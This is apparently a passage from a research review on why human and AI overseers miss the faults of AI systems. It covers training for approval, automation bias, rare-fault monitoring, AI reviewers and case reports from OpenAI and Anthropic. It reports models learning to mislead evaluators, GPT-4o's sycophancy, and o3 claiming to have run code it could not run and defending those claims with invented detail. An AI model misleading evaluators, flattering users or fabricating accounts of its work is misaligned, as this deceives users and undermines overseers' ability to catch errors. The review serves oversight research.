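The remedy did not help participants answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. An overseer could still benefit, because they can send a doubtful output to an expert without knowing the right answer.

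In practice, a model's wording often doesn't match its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. Telling a model how likely something is may not be enough to make its wording accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models put probabilities into words fairly consistently but not accurately, and did worse when they had to describe uncertainty.

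Readers also respond differently to such wording. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which used medical questions, some participants used uncertainty marks on individual words to decide what to check. Others didn't understand where the marks came from, noticed that they didn't always match the quality of the answer, or simply trusted the AI. How much people rely on a statement can also depend on how certain the system usually sounds. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on a moderately confident statement from a system that usually sounded certain than on the same statement from one that usually sounded unsure.

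A more basic limit in divergent cases is that the remedy works only if the model becomes less confident when it goes wrong. If an agent's record has been shortened and no longer contains the instruction to wait, the agent may have no reason to be uncertain about going ahead.

### Training for approval

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that models write overly convincing explanations partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had tested a version of this on small models that are now old. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, rewarding outputs that scored well with an automatic stand-in for human evaluators. Then 35 experienced readers judged answers and 10 programming students judged programs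 from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward designed for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general-purpose reward | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

These figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain them. The training also hardly improved accuracy. Evaluators did not try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs after training than before.

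Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, so readers had fewer inconsistencies to help them notice errors. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed every test the evaluators tried. The trained model's code also had fewer of the familiar mistakes that evaluators often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

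Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The program that gave the rewards did not see the story. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

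Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the paper shows little about how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

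That seems right, but the human results are still useful. Even with the story in front of them, the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from a model trained with rewards for sounding right. The same could happen wherever raters judge a feature without checking it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or just looks sourced, and procedures for collecting preferences skip that step.

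Training could also make the remaining errors harder to catch without teaching a model to persuade anyone. Suppose that a system has 80 conspicuous faults and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous faults and 20% of the subtle ones. In each round, developers fix every fault that reviewers catch:

| | Conspicuous faults | Subtle faults | Faults reviewers catch next | Share caught |
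|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 76 | 76% |
| After one round | 8 | 16 | 10.4 | 43% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 24% |

The system's faults have fallen by about 86%, from 100 to about 14, but the number that reviewers catch has fallen by 96%, so the system looks better than it is. Wen and colleagues' result was worse because errors became harder to catch without becoming much rarer.

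In Wen and colleagues' programming test, errors became harder to catch even as the code became harder for people to read, with more tangled structure and fewer clearly separated parts. (Chandna and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on program length may have encouraged such code.) A humanlike surface does not easily explain this result. But human expectations may still influence which errors survive. If reviewers mainly check for slips that human programmers make, training will remove those first and leave errors that reviewers don't look for.

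Raters can also reward the wrong behavior because they are mistaken themselves. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices two chatbots, one much more inclined to agree with them, and the vast majority could not tell the chatbots' response styles apart. One participant rated the less agreeable chatbot as unreliable because it had rejected the participant's mistaken theory. Training on ratings like this would make a model agree more often with people who are wrong.

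### Varying the humanlike cues

Unlike these experiments, one by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied how human the AI seemed. They gave 199 people either a neutral or a warm chatbot to help with six difficult factual questions. The chatbot gave right answers to three questions, chosen at random, and wrong answers to the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong answer was a type of mosquito.

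Yazan and colleagues had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers so that the content stayed the same. The rewritten answers opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis, and ended with a friendly offer to continue. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did.

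This is fairly direct evidence that a humanlike manner can make people accept errors, but it concerns only one kind of manner. Many capable human assistants don't write with emojis, so the result may be about friendliness more than humanlikeness. Participants also rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the neutral one, at 5.7 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Presenting information as a conversation may have a similar effect. Anderl and colleagues (2024) compared a voice assistant, a chatbot and static text in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. According to Yazan and colleagues, conversational presentation made information seem more credible and made people worse at detecting inaccuracies. Participants only watched or listened to someone else's supposed conversation, so the effect could differ in real use.

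*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* showed people the same health texts as chatbot conversations, articles, or forum discussions. Participants rated chatbot conversations and articles equally credible overall, but they rated false texts more credible as chatbot conversations than as articles. Forum discussions showed a similar pattern and received the highest credibility ratings. People write both articles and forum posts, so the conversational form probably matters more here than whether the source is a person or an AI.

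Smaller cues had smaller effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents, identical except that one began half its responses with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" Participants saw how confident the agent sounded but not its answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. The greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.7%. One ungrammatical greeting, "I can assist with you that", made the agent seem 8% less humanlike but still raised reliance by 1.7%. Differences in reliance between participants were more closely related to how competent they thought the agent was than to how warm or humanlike it seemed. Because the answers were hidden, the experiment measured willingness to rely on the agent and could not test whether people noticed errors.

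A humanlike cue can also make people more careful. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people relied less on hedged answers to medical questions when the hedges used personal pronouns, such as "I'm not sure". Removing the first person from an AI system's output could therefore make its warnings less effective.

### Null results and what the designs separate

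Several studies found little or no link between how people think of an AI system and how much they trust or rely on it. In Inie (2024), *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 954 people read about fictitious AI products, and descriptions in human terms did not make them more trusting overall. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found almost no correlation between people's general tendency to anthropomorphize and their reliance on language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting models as companions, tools or machines did not change reliance overall, although people who saw them presented as machines relied less on inconsistent answers. That exception is consistent with a less human image making people more alert to visible signs of error, but it is a single result from a study that found no overall effect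 on reliance.

These null results contrast with the black-box experiment, in which a plainer presentation helped people decide when to use an AI. Changing the label may matter more when people are choosing which tasks to delegate than when they already have an answer to read.

Other studies have measured only impressions. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that a warmer chatbot changed every perception the study measured, including trust and closeness, but greater trust does not necessarily mean that people miss more errors. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) confirmed with 1,101 people that a chatbot's humanlike behavior makes it seem more human. It also found that, for most such behaviors, more than half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange.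 Experiments that show people one answer at a time may therefore underestimate the effect of a long conversation.

Some of these designs separate humanlikeness from accuracy. Yazan and colleagues varied the manner while keeping the facts the same, and the health study varied the format of identical texts. Comparing different models would not separate the two, because training that makes a model more humanlike can also change its accuracy. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models to express feelings and found that they answered questions less truthfully than versions trained to do the opposite.

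The effects of humanlikeness and fluency are harder to separate. Yazan and colleagues' warm answers were longer as well as friendlier, and longer text can raise confidence by itself. Studies that change only the description of a system avoid this problem, but they don't vary how humanlike its prose is. None of the experiments described here varied humanlikeness and fluency independently, for example by comparing clumsy but personal answers with polished but mechanical ones that contained the same errors.

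## Experiments on watching a system that rarely fails

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was often wrong. Yazan and colleagues' chatbots, for example, answered half of the questions wrong. But someone monitoring a deployed agent may see no failure for weeks, as Summer Yue did with the test inbox. People tend to miss the rare failures of any reliable system, even one that is nothing like a person. This tendency is the strongest alternative explanation for what the report attributes to humanlike behavior.

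### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits long before chatbots were widely used. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the automated system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow the system's recommendation although it is wrong. Complacency means monitoring or cross-checking the system too little, and it can cause either error. Yue would have made an error of omission if she had left the agent running overnight and checked nothing, and an error of commission if she had approved a list of deletions that included mail she needed.

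*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and explains both in terms of attention. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Users of AI agents are normally in this situation, since the point of an agent is to free them for other work.

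Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants control a simulated flight by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. As the automation became more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was very poor. It also got worse as they gained experience with the system. One part of the research tested whether people would detect a single failure over three sessions, a task similar to watching an AI for a rare divergent case. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were worse monitors.

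Aircraft displays do not act like humans, so a humanlike manner cannot explain these results. But people do not always get worse at detecting failures as reliability rises. They have sometimes detected failures about equally well at 70%, 85% and 95% reliability, so the decline may depend on the task or appear mainly in systems that almost never fail.

A good record can also hide a gradual decline. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyzed how 60 people responded when a decision aid became less reliable without any announcement. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability, then either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants reported small drops less often when the aid had started at 90%, even though those drops should have been statistically easier to detect. A drop from 90% to 85% increases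 errors by half, from 10 to 15 in every 100, while a drop from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss rare targets when searching is their only task. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

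Suppose that a reviewer of AI outputs misses faults at the same rates, and that 100 of the outputs are faulty:

| | Half of outputs are faulty | 1% of outputs are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the reviewer reads | 200 | 10,000 |
| Faulty outputs caught | 93 | 70 |
| Faulty outputs missed | 7 | 30 |
| Missed faults per 10,000 outputs | 350 | 30 |

When faults are rare, the reviewer misses over four times as many of the 100. Fewer faults get through per output, but only because there were far fewer to begin with. A company that counted complaints would see a large improvement and might not realize that its reviewers had become much worse at catching faults.

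Reading text differs from searching images of luggage, so the exact rates may not apply. But researchers have found the effect in many kinds of search, including for mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible. Their targets are also rarer than those in most experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put target prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

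How often each kind of target appears seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The researchers concluded that players adjusted their search to the frequency of individual items.

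If reviewers do the same, an AI system's ordinary errors will do little to keep them alert to strange ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists weaknesses as varied as counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. A reviewer who corrects miscounted objects every day gets no practice at noticing that an agent has lost an instruction.

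### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to report it

Reviewers might miss more faults because they have become worse at telling faulty outputs from good ones, or because they demand more evidence before reporting a fault. Signal detection theory measures these separately. If H is the share of faults that a reviewer reports (the hit rate) and F is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly reports (the false-alarm rate), then:

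d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell faults from good outputs. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to report a fault.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives average hit and correct-rejection rates for people searching images at two levels of prevalence. From these averages, one can calculate rough values of d′ and c:

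| | Target in 50% of images | Target in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 58% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Participants could tell targets from other items about as well as before, but had become more reluctant to report a target. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* similarly found slightly lower sensitivity when targets were rare, but a much larger change in the criterion for reporting them.

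People sometimes miss a rare target partly because they have answered "nothing there" so often that they start to give that answer before they have finished looking. They catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last response. An approval screen that let reviewers take back a click might help in the same way, as long as the agent had not yet acted on the approval.

Some reluctance to report faults is reasonable when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 93% of faulty outputs and wrongly reports 2% of good ones. If half of 10,000 outputs are faulty, 4,650 reports are right and 100 are wrong. If only 1% are faulty, 93 reports are right and 198 are wrong, and colleagues who have to deal with them will soon complain.

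The best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each mistake costs. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, a reviewer should report an output when the evidence in it favors a fault by a ratio of more than:

[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the required ratio is 1 when half of the outputs are faulty and 99 when 1% are. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio at 1% is 1 again. Reviewers who adjust for how rare faults are but not for how harmful a miss is will therefore set their threshold much too high.

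### How much a sensible reviewer would check

A reviewer also has to decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. Repairing a fault takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later.

If a share q of drafts is faulty, the first minute of checking finds a fault with probability about q/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q is greater than κ/(c − R), a threshold Lijo calls q†. Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†).

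In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find a fault and 10 to repair it, and a missed fault costs 600 minutes. The threshold is then about 0.85%, and an ideal reviewer would get these results:

| Share of drafts with a fault | Minutes spent checking each draft | Share of faults missed | Missed faults per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1.7% | 85 |
| 10% | 12 | 8.5% | 85 |
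| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 85 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

So even a perfectly rational reviewer would miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In this example the increase is much steeper than in the baggage-screening experiment. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, making it more reliable saves the reviewer time, but just as many faults get through.

Checking for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 drafts would be worthwhile only if missing it wasted more than about 50,000 minutes of work, or over 800 hours. Few office mistakes waste that much time, but a spoiled safety test might.

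Lijo calculates that, compared with an ideal reviewer who knows the true rate of faults, a reviewer who believes it is m times lower loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided that faults are common enough for this reviewer to check at all. Overestimating the rate wastes less time than underestimating it by the same factor. In the example, a reviewer who believes the rate is ten times too high loses 7 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is a tenth of the true rate loses 33.5.

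Expectations about people could still matter here. An overseer who judges the risk of a strange fault by how often a careful colleague would make it may greatly underestimate the real rate, and so check too little even by Lijo's standard. The overseer may also spend the available time looking for the mistakes a colleague would make.

Bailey and Scerbo's results show that people can monitor a machine badly even when it does not seem human. A humanlike manner may still make monitoring worse, but none of these experiments compared a humanlike system with a mechanical one that failed equally rarely. The rarity of failures explains only why people do not check the system or notice its errors, not why someone who notices the deleted mail suspects the agent of defiance.

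### People reviewing the work of language models

Users of AI agents often have to approve actions one by one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan says. Trusting a plan is reasonable with a conscientious colleague, who rarely forgets it halfway through, but an agent may lose its plan when its software shortens its record.

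The consultants mentioned earlier, who misjudged what GPT-4 could do, provide evidence on errors of commission. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave them a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. Lijo gives the results:

| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

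Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and were more often wrong, as we would expect if they trusted it too much. Those who had also received an overview of prompting did worst, so learning to use a system may not help people supervise it. But Lijo points out that well-calibrated workers would also check little if a wrong answer had few consequences for them, which is plausible in an experiment. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

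The rarity of failures cannot explain this result, because the researchers chose a task on which the model usually did badly. AI assistance also does not always make professionals hasty. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), which Lijo also summarizes, physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning.

Reviewers need to be able to act on the errors they notice. Yue, for example, noticed the deletions but could not stop them from her phone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats successful error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work.

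### Planted faults and deciding first

If reviewers miss faults because they are rare, one remedy is to show them more faults. Airports insert images of weapons among those that baggage screeners see, and a company could similarly plant faulty outputs among an AI system's real ones. Raising the share of faults from p to r in a stream of N outputs takes N(r − p)/(1 − r) planted faults. With one real fault in 10,000 outputs, reaching a 1% share takes 100 planted faults, and reaching 50% takes 9,998, which nearly doubles the number of outputs to review.

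*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cancer cases into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice. The time these extra cases take might be better spent on a second look.

Planting faults may be especially ineffective at helping reviewers catch divergent cases. If reviewers adjust to the frequency of each kind of fault, as players in the luggage game did, planting familiar faults will mainly keep them alert to familiar faults, and nobody can plant a fault they have not thought of. But planted faults can be used to estimate how much reviewers miss, which a clean record cannot. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted faults, they probably miss about 30% of real faults of the same kind.

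*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when they had more intrinsic motivation or received false feedback. An employer could hardly keep misleading professional reviewers about their results, and perhaps should not try. Still, Lijo's calculation suggests that errors in this direction would do fairly little harm.

Reviewers could also form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, a tendency known as anchoring. Deciding first would avoid this, but it can use up the time the AI was supposed to save. In Lijo's hypothetical example, a one-page financial brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand and 34 minutes with an AI draft and careful checking.

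A simpler version would be to write down in advance what the agent must not do. A rule such as "no deletions without approval" requires no theory of how agents fail, and ordinary software could enforce it without depending on anyone's attention. But such a list covers only the dangers the reviewer thinks of.

### AI reviewers

Many organizations now use one language model to review another's work. A model does not get bored, but it can be a poor reviewer for other reasons. Experiments on AI reviewers test models, so they are not evidence about human complacency.

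In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts and had two older open models review them. One abstract, for example, claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. The models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify claims raised this to 22.2%. Without that instruction, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising.

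When the models received only the text of a manuscript, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. A human reviewer would be very unlikely to do this, so AI reviewers can introduce strange new failures. Newer models may do much better on all of these measures.

A model can also reject too much. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, for example by being too expensive, and the models always had a customer review that revealed the problem. Every model judged each recommendation with four levels of procedural trace, an account of the steps that the recommending assistant had supposedly taken. The levels ranged from no trace to a long one that, for a bad recommendation,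 included a false statement that the assistant had verified the requirement the restaurant failed.

Such a claim rarely fooled the reviewing models. In 4,551 judgments, they caught at least 99% of bad recommendations on average at every level of detail. But they rejected 60% of correct recommendations when given a detailed trace, up from 39% without one. In the worst case, a model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same while the criterion (c) moved toward rejection, the opposite of the shift seen in people searching for rare targets.

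Some false rejections occurred because the models could not tell which restaurant each customer review described. Labeling the reviews reduced the worst model's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. Two Claude models were much less sensitive to the trace than the three open models. Because the evidence of a fault was always visible, the experiment does not show whether a confident trace could hide a less obvious fault, such as a revealing file name in a safety test.

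These false alarms would be a much bigger problem if faults were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches all 10 but also rejects 60% of the 990 good ones. Only 1.7% of the 604 rejected outputs are faulty, so a person who checked only those would still be looking for very rare faults. For half of the rejected outputs to be faulty, the AI reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%.

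AI reviewers also depend on what people tell them about the system they are checking. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Some briefs had one figure deliberately changed, and the reviewer could look up the originals. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

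The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer's instructions made skipping the check the right choice at a 3% rate, so it skipped checks because it had been given the wrong rate, not because it was careless in the way a tired person might be.

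Warning the reviewer did not help. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so it missed errors only when it had not looked.

Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate test, the reviewer received no information about the drafter, so it checked every line of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Lijo concludes that the review was unnecessary at these stakes, but that nobody could have known this without first checking many briefs.

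## Case reports from release reviews and deployed systems

Lijo had planted the errors in those briefs and could therefore count the ones that got through. A company that releases an AI system learns what its reviewers missed only if something later exposes it. Several companies have published accounts of such faults. These accounts are the best available evidence of how overseers miss things in practice, although each company decides what to include.

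### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review.

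OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It ran safety evaluations, aimed mostly at harm by malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

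The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some of the designers who tested it said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had no sycophancy test that an update had to pass before release. The company had to weigh a few testers' misgivings against the good scores, and it decided to release the update.

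OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, so the A/B tests could hardly have caught the sycophancy, and users' approval helped the update pass review. The same tendency affected training, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

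This case shows two of the four ways of misreading a case, a failure to test and a partial failure to notice. It does not clearly show a non-human fault, because flattery is a familiar human failing. Human expectations were the better guide here, since the designers who judged the model by how it felt to talk to came closest to catching the problem, which the scores did not reveal. Willison (2025) considers it OpenAI's biggest mistake that the company trusted the scores over the vibe checks.

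The model suddenly began flattering users everywhere at once, which a human employee would not do with clients. A reviewer who thinks of a model as having a settled character might see little reason to re-examine that character after a small change in training, and OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update". But engineers also underestimate small updates to ordinary software, so that expectation may not have come from thinking of the model as humanlike.

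The testers' unease also looks more decisive now than it could have at the time. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of the 35 updates that worry them, about 23%, are then bad, so a company that held back all 35 would delay more than three good updates for each bad one it stopped. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and without that figure nobody can tell how much weight their unease deserved.

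### Faults in the systems that run a model

A better candidate for a non-human failure is the trouble that users had with Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. The cause was not in the models' training. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to three faults in the software and hardware that ran them:

| Fault | Effect on the output | Introduced | First fix |
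|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers | August 5 | September 4 |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next word | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration | August 25 | September 4 |

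No competent person writing in English inserts a Thai character and carries on as if nothing had happened. The pattern of failures was also unlike a person's, because with the compiler bug the same request could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before it or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, in part because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final answer gives full marks to a solution with a mistake in the middle if the model recovers from it. Claude's general competence therefore hid the fault. This is close to the claim that usually humanlike behavior conceals the exceptions, but Anthropic was misled by test scores, which could also have misled reviewers who had never compared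 Claude to a person.

The misrouting also affected few requests at first, about 0.8% of those sent to one model, Sonnet 4. If those requests failed 20 percentage points more often than others, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users repeatedly got bad responses while others noticed nothing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's description of "a confusing mix of reports" with no obvious single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

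Anthropic's reviewers thus failed to notice the faults and then struggled to find the cause. The fault that produced foreign characters lasted 8 days before its first fix, while the misrouting lasted 30. Three faults are too few to establish a pattern, and the misrouting affected few people for most of that time. Still, it makes sense that a fault putting Thai into English sentences was easier to track down than one that only made answers worse.

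Ordinary weaknesses in software testing may explain much of this. InfoQ also quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

### A coding agent that lost its reasoning

Anthropic had similar trouble the following spring with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes behind a month of complaints: a deliberate reduction in how long the model reasoned by default, an instruction to keep its messages short, and a bug that resembles the inbox case.

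Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session record so the model can see why it made earlier edits. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the software to reduce cost. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but by mistake it kept deleting at every later step, leaving only the most recent block. The agent continued working with less and less record of its reasons. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd choices of tools.

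A break triggered the agent's forgetfulness, whereas a manager whose employee became forgetful might suspect overwork and suggest a break. Someone testing the agent as they would test a person would give it long, difficult tasks and have no reason to check how it behaved after an hour of inactivity. As with Summer Yue's inbox, the fault depended on a condition that hardly matters for people, and it removed text from the record.

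Anthropic does not say that anyone reasoned this way, and the engineers who wrote the change knew they were handling software. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the company's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were also using different versions of the program from those the public used. After user complaints prompted an investigation, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A human template could have contributed to the missing test, but the account contains no direct evidence that it did.

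The instruction to write less shows how easily a modest decline can escape a test. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with it. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Suppose that the drop was from 70% of tasks to 67%. If each version attempts n tasks, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / n]

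With 500 tasks this is about 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce or hide a 3-point difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 3,750 tasks per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same ones. Outsiders also needed a lot of data. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses in documenting a shift in Claude's behavior.

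Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code change that had caused the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for AI review, but Anthropic already knew which change to show them. We cannot tell from this result how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have objected to.

### Invented work and declarations of love

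In the Claude faults, a hidden cause made the output worse, but output can also look entirely normal while describing something that could not have happened. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce found this in a version of OpenAI's o3 that they tested before its release in 2025. The model could not run code, but it claimed to have run some on its own laptop and copied the results into its answer. When the researchers challenged such claims, it often defended them with more invented detail.

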